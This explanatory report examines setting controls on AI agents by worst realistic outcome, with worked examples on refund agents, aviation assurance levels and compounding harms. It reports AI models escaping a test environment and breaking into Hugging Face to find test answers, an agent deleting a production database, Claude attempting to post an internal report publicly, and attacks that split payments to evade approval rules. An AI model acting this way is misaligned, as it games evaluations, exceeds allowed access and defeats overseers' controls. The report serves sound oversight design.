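# Whether Setting AI Controls by the Worst Realistic Outcome Misses Compounding and Extreme Harms

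## What it means to set AI controls by the worst realistic outcome

Organisations that use AI systems have to decide how much freedom to give each one. Some systems only answer questions, while others, called AI agents, take actions with tools, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. A company will gain little from an agent if a person must approve everything it does, but without any checks a mistake will sooner or later cause harm. Much of the published guidance uses a rule from security engineering, which is to work out the worst thing that could realistically happen if the system failed and make the controls as strong as that outcome warrants. A control here is any measure that limits or checks what an AI system does, such as a permission, a human approval, monitoring, a spending limit or security around the system itself.

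The same rule applies to both small and large decisions. A firm can use it to decide whether a support agent may close a ticket alone, and an AI company can use a version of it to decide how heavily to guard a new model.

### The rule in four steps

The assessor starts by listing what the system can do. tianpan.co's *Agent Blast Radius* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends ignoring the product description and writing down what each tool could do at its maximum scope. A calendar tool that the team thinks of as read-only may also be able to delete appointments.

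Next, the assessor imagines the system failing. The agent may simply misunderstand a request. *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, gives the example of an agent that buys a plane ticket when a user sends it to buy baking supplies. Or an attacker may take over the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in an email it will read. The assessor assumes that some failure will happen and does not need to know which.

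The assessor then picks the realistic worst outcome from the failures on the list, meaning the most severe one they judge plausible enough to plan for. Counting failures cannot replace this step, because a count does not show how severe each failure is. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* (2026) points out that a test recording only whether an attack on an agent succeeded gives the same mark to an agent that drafted a wrong message and one that deleted a code repository.

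The last step is to assign controls. Organisations rarely design controls for each case, and instead sort cases into tiers, which are classes of actions, systems or models that receive the same strength of control. tianpan.co describes four tiers: actions that run automatically, actions that run but leave a record so that a person can review and reverse them within hours, actions that wait for a person's confirmation, and actions that the infrastructure blocks or that need several people's approval. According to the post, telling a model to ask before deleting anything does not prevent a deletion, because the model may not follow the instruction when given an unusual input, so software outside the model has to intercept the action.

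### Blast radius and the unit of assessment

The third step tries to measure what engineers call a system's blast radius, which is everything a failure could damage before something outside the system stops it. Engineers used the term for computing infrastructure before anyone applied it to agents. For example, a misconfigured load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can take down one service or every service behind it, depending on how the engineers connected them. The NHI Management Group, which works on the security of the accounts and keys that software uses, describes an agent's blast radius as an exposure boundary that covers what the agent can touch before a human intervenes or an automatic mechanism contains it.

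The size of the radius depends on what stops the failure, and how soon. A post on tianpan.co describes how an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, deleted an entire production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds while trying to fix a credential mismatch. No person was going to step in that quickly, so only the agent's permissions could have limited the damage, and they included a right to delete that none of its legitimate tasks required. *Pre-Deployment Autonomy Red Lines* (2026), another post on the site, recommends keeping backups on independent infrastructure that the agent cannot reach. The agent would still be just as error-prone, but the radius would be much smaller.

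Before estimating a blast radius, the assessor has to choose the unit of assessment, which is the thing that receives a tier. It may be one action, one agent, one model, or everything running at once. Practitioners choose different units. *The blast radius principle* (2026), an article on coding assistants, is about keeping the worst case of any single command small. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser sets the level for each kind of action within a workflow. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The agent can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message, so reading and deleting deserve different levels of independence. All three units are small, and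 none of them accounts for how often the agent will act.

### Realistic, conceivable and expected

The realistic worst outcome is easy to confuse with two other quantities. An invented case with round numbers separates them.

Suppose an agent that clears old records out of a company's systems has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of wiping the customer database, which would cost $2 million. The expected harm from that failure is the probability times the loss, or $2,000 a year. (With several possible failures, one adds up the expected harm from each.) The worst realistic outcome is the full $2 million loss. The assessor uses probability only to decide whether the event is plausible enough to plan for. The worst conceivable outcome has no obvious limit. For example, one of the customers might be a hospital, the database might hold the only copy of its dosage records, and patients might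 die.

Suppose a second agent labels support tickets and gets 2,000 of them wrong each year, wasting $5 of staff time on each. Its expected harm is $10,000 a year, five times that of the first agent, but no single action can waste more than $5. The labelling agent is the bigger problem if the company ranks the two by expected harm, but the record-clearing agent is 400,000 times worse if it ranks them by the worst outcome of a single action.

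If an organisation set controls by the worst conceivable outcome, almost every system would be in the top tier. For example, an agent that can send email could conceivably persuade someone to start a war. Considering only realistic outcomes is meant to keep the ranking useful, but it leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment.

Expected harm is a serious alternative to the worst realistic outcome as a basis for setting controls, and some experts prefer it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines tiers by expected harm. In its example, a risk manager might accept a system with an 85% chance of fairly trivial harm, or one with a 1% chance of serious harm, but reject both if those chances rose to 95% and 5%. A rule based only on the worst outcome cannot make that distinction, because a 1%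 chance and a 5% chance of the same serious harm have the same worst outcome. Both belong in the same tier unless the assessor decides that 1% is too unlikely to count as realistic and excludes the event.

Official guidance tends to mix the two approaches. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that no agent perform high-impact actions without prior human approval, a rule that does not depend on likelihood.

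### Permissions for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes guidance for organisations that deploy agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists factors that affect each. Two of the impact factors recur in nearly every such scheme. One is whether the agent can only read data or can also change it. An agent that only reads a database cannot damage it, though it may still leak what it reads. The other is whether anyone can reverse the change. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but an email sent to an outside party cannot be taken back, and a contract or sale made by mistake creates obligations that remain afterwards.

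The framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore company that handed its internal IT requests to an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a human could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | What the agent may do |
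|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Acts without an engineer; the user confirms or pushes back; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partially reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to integrations, failed connections | Diagnoses and proposes a fix; an engineer signs off before anything runs |
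| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Production deployments, security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

None of the three questions concerns likelihood, and the first assumes that the agent has already erred. The Dayos scheme therefore follows the principle unusually strictly, more so than the framework that reproduces it. The company judges each type of ticket by what a mistake on one ticket would do.

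Dayos justifies the light checks in Tier 1 by arguing that staff can undo every action there, so errors leave no lasting damage. That seems right for password resets but is less convincing for access requests. If the agent grants somebody access to the wrong folder and the reviewer catches it at the next audit, the company can withdraw the access, but it cannot retrieve whatever the person copied in the meantime. As with blast radius, how fully the company can reverse an action depends on how quickly it detects the error.

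Other bodies make roughly the same distinctions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises departments to make agents read-only by default where possible. It says a person should confirm any action that changes a system's state (sending, publishing, approving or spending) unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. OpenAI's criteria for rating a tool are read-only or write access, reversibility, the account permissions it requires, and financial impact.

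### Safeguards for whole models

The principle also applies at a much larger scale, to an entire AI model. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its tools, because thousands of customers will connect it to their own. Instead, the developer tests the model and lists its capabilities. One test might measure how much more the model helps a person synthesise a dangerous biological agent than an ordinary internet search does. The developer then imagines a malicious user misusing the model, or the model pursuing goals its designers did not intend. Controls to match these failures range from content filters to not releasing the model at all.

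Caputo and colleagues sketch four risk tiers for AI systems, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and fix the response to each in advance. They want developers to classify a system repeatedly, from before its main training run until after its release, and to withhold it if no mitigation brings the risk down to an acceptable level. They want this process to use probabilities wherever these can be estimated. They note that most developers have so far relied on capability tests, which are simpler and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how likely a harm is. In effect, developers who do this focus less on expected harm and more on what the model could do in the wrong hands. Leading AI companies have written such rules into their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability levels to safeguards.

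Deciding which capability should trigger which safeguard involves a good deal of guesswork. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), which calls such triggers "tripwires", described the main actors as making educated guesses about where to put them and refining the guesses over time. An abstract among Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that a capabilities-first approach is not yet mature enough to support systematic governance. It proposes complementing that approach by looking at the setting in which a system operates, what that setting enables the system to do, and what permissions the system has. Dayos and tianpan.co ask the same questions about a single agent.

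### An agent that issues refunds

The rest of this report uses the example of an online retailer whose agent answers complaints and issues refunds. The agent can refund up to $50 at a time, and it issues 200,000 refunds a day.

The four steps can be applied to a single refund. The agent can send a customer money, and it might fail by paying someone who has no claim. The worst realistic outcome is a loss of $50, which is also close to the worst conceivable outcome because the software rejects anything larger. The retailer may never get the money back, which is a reason for stricter control, and IMDA names payments among the irreversible actions that may call for human approval. But IMDA also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount, and OpenAI specifies "large refunds" in its list of actions that need human oversight. A retailer can write off $50. Checking every refund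 would also be impractical, because 200,000 refunds a day at thirty seconds each would take nearly 1,700 hours of human work. The refund therefore falls in the lowest tier, and the agent issues it without human approval.

Every step of that reasoning is sensible, and there are two reasons to distrust the result.

Small harms can add up. The retailer assessed a single refund, but it deployed an agent that issues refunds all day, so a flaw in the agent's judgment would affect more than one customer. The Government of Canada gives mass emails and bulk updates as cases in which a small mistake escalates quickly. Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes agents that make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. A defender of the principle can answer that the retailer applied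 it badly. Blast radius, properly defined, covers everything that happens before something outside the system stops the failure, so if the accounts department is the first to notice, at the end of the day, the radius is a day's refunds. That is a fair reply, but it means that the tier depends on the unit assessed, such as one refund or a day's refunds, and the four steps do not specify which unit to use.

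The other objection is that the word "realistic" can exclude the events that matter most. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of the answers to a test. A year earlier, few assessors would probably have named a break-in at another company as the realistic worst outcome of an internal test. Leaving out improbable disasters matters little if they are only somewhat worse than ordinary failures. But if losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare extreme events make up a large share of the total, the excluded outcomes may account for most of the harm.

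## The argument for setting controls this way

The argument for setting controls by the worst realistic outcome has five premises. Organisations have limited attention and money for controls. The stakes of AI uses vary by orders of magnitude, so uniform controls would be too strict for most uses and too weak for a few. When a technology is new, it is easier to judge how bad a failure would be than how likely it is. A limit on possible damage helps even when nobody foresees how the system will fail. Finally, tiers are simple enough for staff to follow and for auditors to check. If these premises are right, an organisation should put its strongest controls where a failure would do the most damage.

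### Attention is limited

The best evidence on attention comes from coding agents, many of which ask the user's permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command partway through each coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

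The testers had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful on real projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval as the default. But a survey by university researchers had a similar result. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported doing so more than others did for six of the seven types of action.

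Asking the user to approve every action takes time. If attention also falls as prompts accumulate, each prompt about a harmless action makes the user a little less likely to catch a dangerous one. This is a good reason to save human approval for severe cases.

It would not be enough, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Some people may not understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, a much higher rate than for commands. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than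 danger, but they suggest that people read proposals they can understand.

Not everyone would call this fatigue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks experienced users have come to trust the agent, and now watch it and step in instead of approving each step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Either way, stepping in works only if the damage is slow enough to interrupt, and nobody could have interrupted the agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds.

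A more serious objection is that software can do the reviewing without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode passes each action to a classifier, an automated check that blocks actions it rates too risky. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers were also given, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. An organisation that can check everything this easily has less need to ration review. But the classifier still let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The classifier also applies the principle, since it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

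### Stakes differ by orders of magnitude

The worst single action costs $50 for the refund agent and $2 million for the record-clearing agent in the earlier example, 40,000 times as much. Real agents seem to vary widely too. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made through its public developer interface and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. It also had its model Claude rate the calls for risk from 1 to 10. Average ratings for groups of similar calls included 1.7 for sending meeting reminders, 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records and 6.0 for planting code that steals access keys, although Anthropic suspects many of the riskiest calls were tests.

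A person spending thirty seconds on each call would need about 8,300 hours to check the whole sample and about 67 hours to check the irreversible calls. Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, concludes that most controls are overhead for an agent that only reads and whose mistakes do little damage and are easy to correct in time.

These figures are limited because they describe calls one at a time. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not link the calls into sequences, so a thousand individually reversible edits that together ruined a database would still have counted as reversible. The premise holds despite this, because sequences of actions also differ in their stakes. For example, a day of meeting reminders can do less harm than a day of access to medical records. But the 0.8% does not measure the share of agent activity that needs strict control.

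### Severity is easier to judge than probability

The retailer's engineers can check the payment software's settings to see the most its agent can refund at once. To find out how often the agent will pay a false claim, they would have to predict how the model will respond to messages customers have not yet written. Some of those customers will be fraudsters, who change their approach when it stops working. The developer may also replace the model within months, and the old error rate may not apply to the new one.

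Older technologies pose the same difficulty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has decades of flight records, but its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) treats numerical estimates of crew and maintenance errors as currently infeasible. The FAA instead asks manufacturers to check that crews will recognise a failure and have a reasonable chance of responding in time.

One objection is that people misjudge severity too. Lorica notes that in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the network isolation was weaker than assumed. Anyone who had worked out the worst outcome from the intended design would have got it wrong. Permission settings can also mislead. Anthropic found that many Claude Code users had written rules allowing any command that starts with "python", which sounds narrow but permits practically anything. Severity is easy to judge when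 software enforces a limit, as when the payment system rejects any refund above $50, because the assessor can check the limit instead of forecasting. Without an enforced limit, the assessor has to decide which outcomes are plausible, which requires judging probability.

Probability also becomes easier to judge as a system is used. Suppose the retailer audits 3,000 refunds at random and finds no false payments. It can then be about 95% confident that fewer than one refund in 1,000 is false. (In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.) At 200,000 refunds a day, that puts the loss below about $10,000 a day. An audit of this size is too small to give a useful estimate for a failure that happens once in ten million refunds. So the premise is convincing for rare, severe failures, but much less so for frequent, small ones, which an organisation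 can count.

### Limits on damage work against unforeseen failures

An organisation can limit the damage from a failure without knowing what will cause the failure. In aviation this is called fail-safe design. The FAA tells manufacturers to assume that any single component may fail during any flight, however improbable that is, and to ensure that no such failure is catastrophic.

An incident inside Anthropic shows how the idea applies to agents. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it, but an assessor listing the ways an upload tool could fail would probably not have thought of this one. An agent with no access to public sites could not have leaked the report, whatever its reason for trying. Lorica similarly advises companies not to expect to prevent every failure, but to limit the damage a failure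 can do, detect it quickly and have enough evidence to work out what happened.

A limit can also fail in a way nobody foresaw. OpenAI's isolated test environment was meant to limit damage, but the models got out of it. Nuclear regulators have a related problem when they choose which accidents a plant must withstand. The usual answer is to have several independent limits. The FAA wants manufacturers to rule out any common cause that could disable both a component and whatever is supposed to contain its failure. For an agent, this would mean that the credentials it uses to delete data should not also let it switch off the log. Somebody still has to judge whether the limits are independent and may get it wrong, but two imperfect limits with different weaknesses are better than one.

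Limits also don't prevent harm that occurs within them. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than expected while staying inside the permitted workspace. The refund agent can make any number of bad payments without breaking its $50 limit.

### Tiers are easy to follow and audit

Zeltser proposes that security teams keep their decisions about agents in one table, with a row for each workflow. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse its actions, and what harm remains possible. It also has an expiry date and a list of events that would reopen the decision. An auditor can compare a row with the agent's actual permissions in a few minutes. Checking an estimate of expected harm would take much longer, because the auditor would have to examine every probability behind it.

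Without a written rule, people seem to rely on personal habit. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, including testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, differences between activities explained only 2%, and the remaining 70% was unexplained. If developers were matching autonomy to stakes, the activity would probably matter more.

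A written rule may not change much, however. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did. A team that finds approvals annoying can also describe its workflow so that it falls in a lower tier. Software can help with the first problem by enforcing the tier's controls. Auto mode, for example, sets aside users' broadest permission rules so that commands cannot skip the classifier. But software cannot detect a wrongly chosen tier, so an organisation also needs a reviewer who understands the system and has no stake in which tier is chosen.

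### Assurance levels in aviation software

Aviation has used a version of the principle for decades. Engineers list an aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or malfunctioned. They put each failure into one of five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and the class determines the assurance level of the software that performs the function. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), developers who use the standard should satisfy every objective for their level and produce the documents that prove it.

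The counts in the table come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. The examples for levels A to D come from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which covers the previous edition of the standard.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives | Objectives that need independent checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Fly-by-wire controls | 71 | 33 |
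| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Fuel management | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: physical distress, possibly injuries | Communication between pilots and air traffic control | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | Flight data recorder | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and C differ by only nine objectives, but they differ more in how many objectives someone other than the developer must check.

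The levels depend on severity because nobody can test complex software exhaustively. The FAA explains that engineers may be unable to identify every state such a system can be in, let alone test them all. Engineers therefore make the development process more rigorous as the consequences of failure get worse. AI developers are in a similar position, and this is the best precedent for setting controls by severity when probability is unknown.

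Three features of aviation make the method work. First, engineers know how the software can fail. The FAA's example is a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its code may be very complex, but it can fail only by giving a false alert, giving misleading information or ceasing to predict. Second, the software does the same job on every flight, and developers have to analyse the effects of any change they make to it. Third, similar equipment has a long service record, which manufacturers can use as evidence if they show that the new system is similar enough.

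General-purpose AI has none of these to the same degree. An agent that can run any command can fail in too many ways for a short list, its job changes with each request, and its developer may replace the model before anyone has a long record of it. A narrow agent, such as the refund agent, is closer to the windshear system. It can fail in few ways other than paying a false claim, paying the wrong amount or refusing a valid claim.

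The aviation industry doubts that its existing standards are enough for AI. SAE helps write those standards, and its *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* analyzes why they cannot be reliably used for AI. EUROCAE, a European standards body, points to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". The two set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidelines for machine learning. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the guidelines in June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of projects gives a target of 31 December 2026. The levels are useful because engineers know what to do at each one. Deciding that an AI system belongs in level A is easier than knowing what to do at that level, which engineers are still working out.

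In aviation, too, the FAA classes failures in an aircraft's systems by severity and sets a maximum probability for each class. The limit is about once in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, about once in 10 million for a hazardous one, and about once in a billion for a catastrophic one.

The last figure comes from a limit on total risk. In the safety standard they applied to Concorde, which dates from the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to failures of the aircraft's systems. They therefore allowed all catastrophic system failures together a rate of one in 10 million hours. They assumed that there were at most 100 such failures and divided the allowance equally:

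$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The FAA also warns that failures classed as minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. An AI tier scheme that rates each action separately uses aviation's severity classes without accounting for total risk or combinations of failures.

### Severity as one input or the only input

All five premises support the claim that severity should count in setting controls. The claim that only severity should count also needs a reason to ignore other information. Only two of the premises provide one, namely that probability is hard to estimate and that simple schemes are easier to follow.

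Neither reason is strong. Probability is hard to estimate, which justifies leaving out numbers that nobody knows, but organisations know many of the relevant numbers. The retailer knows without a forecast that its agent issues 200,000 refunds a day and that up to $10 million a day could pass through it. Adding the number of actions to Zeltser's table would take one more column. Aviation combines severity with probability, and its regulators still audit the result.

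The best defence of setting controls by severity alone is that it leaves less room for excuses. A manager who wants looser controls can always say that a failure is very unlikely, and with a new technology nobody can prove otherwise. That is a good reason to distrust low probabilities unsupported by data, but not to ignore how often an agent acts, which anyone can check in the logs. The manager can also make a similar excuse under a severity-only rule, by calling the worst outcome unrealistic.

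Ignoring the total can also let an attacker get around the controls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested schemes in which an agent must ask a person before taking certain actions. Without a limit on the total, an attack that split a payment into small pieces succeeded under every scheme, because the rules allowed each piece without approval. The attack never succeeded when there was a limit on the total.

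## How many low-stakes actions add up to serious harm

An organisation that rates one refund as low-stakes and then lets an agent issue 200,000 a day is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a collection of low-tier actions is itself low-tier. Some properties of individuals carry over to a group in this way, but others do not. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) observed in *What We Together Do* that several old people cannot together be young, but several weak people may together be strong. Low stakes are more like weakness, because many low-stakes actions may together be high-stakes. Compounding harm is serious harm produced by many actions that each look acceptable alone. Attackers can cause it on purpose by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, but it also happens by accident, in more than one way.

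### Five mechanisms

The simplest mechanism is addition. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes commuters who each save a little time by driving instead of taking the bus. One extra car might delay a thousand other people by two seconds each. Nobody would complain about two seconds, but the delays add up to about 33 minutes, and if most people drive, everyone loses a lot of time every day. The harm from each act doesn't depend on how many others there are, so the total is the number of acts times the average harm.

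Sometimes small actions do little harm until their combined effect crosses a threshold. Suppose the retailer's bank can call in a large loan if the retailer's cash falls below $20 million. Bad refunds might reduce the cash by $50 at a time for months without further effect, until one that is no worse than the others takes it below the limit and the loan falls due. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, distinguishes the underlying quantity that many acts add to, such as greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, from the harm that people care about, such as the damage from climate change. Here the underlying quantity is the retailer's cash, which it can measure well before any harm appears, but only if it tracks the total.

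In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share a flaw. If the retailer runs copies of one model in twelve countries, and an update makes the model accept any photograph of a broken item as proof of damage, all twelve copies will start paying false claims at about the same time. Twelve human teams would also make mistakes, but probably not the same mistake in the same week.

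A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes the next, often in a different system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives two examples: a failed power station that brings down other parts of a grid, and AI systems that amplify an error by building on one another's output. At the retailer, the agent might record false refund claims as "faulty product". The stock system then withdraws the product from sale because of those records, and the purchasing system cancels the next order from the supplier. No refund cost more than $50, but the retailer has stopped selling a product that had no fault.

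The slowest mechanism is a loss of resilience, in which many small changes leave a system less able to recover from the next shock. Once the agent handles every complaint, the staff who used to judge them move to other jobs and the written procedures go out of date. This does no harm while the agent works. If the retailer then has to switch the agent off, staff who would once have filled in for an afternoon are no longer there, and the problem might take weeks to fix.

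A defender of worst-case controls can again reply that the assessor should have chosen a larger unit of assessment. That works well for simple addition, because an assessor who looks at a whole day of refunds will see the total. It works for common-cause failure if the unit includes every copy of the model. For a threshold, the assessor also has to know how close the organisation already is to the line, which means checking its bank balance as well as the agent's actions. A larger unit helps least with cascades and lost resilience, because the damage occurs in other systems or in what the organisation can no longer do, and an assessor could review every refund the agent ever issued without finding it.

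### The refund agent in numbers

If the agent gets 1% of its refunds wrong, about 2,000 of its 200,000 daily refunds are wrong. At up to $50 each, these errors cost the retailer up to $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. Whether that is serious depends on how many errors the retailer would have without the agent. If human staff used to get 2% wrong, the agent is saving money. Either way, the assessment covered only a single refund, with a worst outcome of $50, so it did not show that losses could reach millions and needed this comparison.

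The average is only part of the problem, because the retailer also needs to know how bad a bad day could be. That depends on whether the errors are independent. For *n* refunds with an error rate of *p*, the variance of the number of errors is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

where ρ is the correlation between errors on any two refunds. A correlation of zero means that an error on one refund gives no information about any other. A correlation of one means that the refunds are either all right or all wrong.

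If ρ is zero, the term in square brackets equals one and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 44. Nearly every day would have between 1,870 and 2,130 errors. The retailer could budget about $107,000 and almost never exceed it.

Now let ρ be 0.01. If one refund is wrong, the chance that any other given refund is also wrong rises from 1% to about 2%. The average is still 2,000 errors a day, but 200,000 refunds form about 20 billion pairs, so even this slight tendency to fail together raises the standard deviation to about 1,990, roughly 45 times what it would be if errors were independent.

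The beta-binomial distribution, a standard way to model this clustering, lets the error rate vary randomly from day to day. With these numbers, about six days in ten would have fewer errors than average, so the agent would usually look better than it is. About two days a year would have more than 10,000 errors, which could cost half a million dollars or more. If errors were independent, such a day would be about 180 standard deviations from the average and would in practice never happen.

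The correlation of 0.01 is invented, and a real figure would have to come from the retailer's own logs. The real correlation is unlikely to be zero, since the same model makes every decision with the same instructions. Correlated errors also weaken the audit described earlier, in which 3,000 correct refunds gave 95% confidence in an error rate below one in 1,000, because that calculation treats the refunds as independent. If all 3,000 came from a single day when the model did well, the retailer would have learned little about how often it errs on other days.

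A flaw that affects every refund is even worse. It could cost up to $10 million a day, and up to $50 million if nobody noticed for five days, which is as much as 500 days of ordinary errors would cost. These are upper limits, because some of those customers would have been owed a refund anyway. But $50 million is a million times the worst outcome of one refund. Apart from the flaw itself, the estimate assumes only the agent's existing refund limit and volume, and an accounts department that takes five days to notice.

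Volume also makes rare failures common. If an event has probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the agent discloses a customer's home address to someone who intends to harm them once in every million refund conversations, on average. An assessor looking at a single conversation might reasonably dismiss this as unrealistic. At 200,000 conversations a day, the chance of at least one such disclosure is about 18% each day and about 75% each week, and the retailer should expect 73 a year. If the disclosures cluster, the chance on any one day will be lower, but the expected number will be the same. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the agent will act before deciding whether a failure is realistic.

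### Knight Capital's trading loss

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through individually small trades. The firm used conventional automated software, not an AI agent, but the case is useful because investigators documented it in detail and it shows several of the mechanisms operating in under an hour.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a program that filled large "parent" orders from customers by sending smaller "child" orders to the market. An old function in the program, Power Peg, originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power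 Peg still worked after the change.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked. When the market opened on 1 August, that server responded to the signal by running Power Peg, which no longer had a working mechanism to stop its trading. While processing 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, involving 397 million shares, and left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

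That is an average of about 100 shares and $115 of loss per trade. Knight did cap how far an individual order's price could be from the market price. The cap did not apply to these 212 orders, and even if it had, it could not have stopped a flood of orders at ordinary prices. No single trade would have brought the firm close to bankruptcy, but the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the combined losses took it to the edge.

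The attempted fix produced a common-cause failure. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

Knight had warnings. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed those emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The account where the unwanted shares were piling up had a limit of $2 million. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. (How to build a limit on totals that does stop things is a matter for a later section.)

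The regulator's lesson from the Knight case largely supports worst-case thinking. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against the firm, SEC official Daniel Hawke said that brokers must ask of every component what would happen if it malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm. This is the blast radius question applied to each component. In its reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it had not considered a malfunction in the program that sent the orders.

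Still, asking the question might not have produced the right answer. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market, and it responded with fixes aimed at that particular mistake. An assessor who used that loss to estimate the worst realistic outcome would have underestimated it by a factor of about 60.

### Whether an imperceptible contribution can be wrong

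Knight's loss was measurable, and every trade contributed to it. Other harms are spread so thinly that no victim notices any single contribution. Someone who defends rating actions one at a time could then argue that each action is completely harmless, so there is no harm to add up.

Parfit tested this claim with two invented cases. In the first, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and no single turn makes a noticeable difference to the pain, but by the end of the day each victim is in agony. In the second case, the Harmless Torturers, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. If an act cannot be wrong when its effects are imperceptible, none of the Harmless Torturers does anything wrong. Parfit thought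 this absurd, and concluded that people should ask both whether an act causes harm by itself and whether it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

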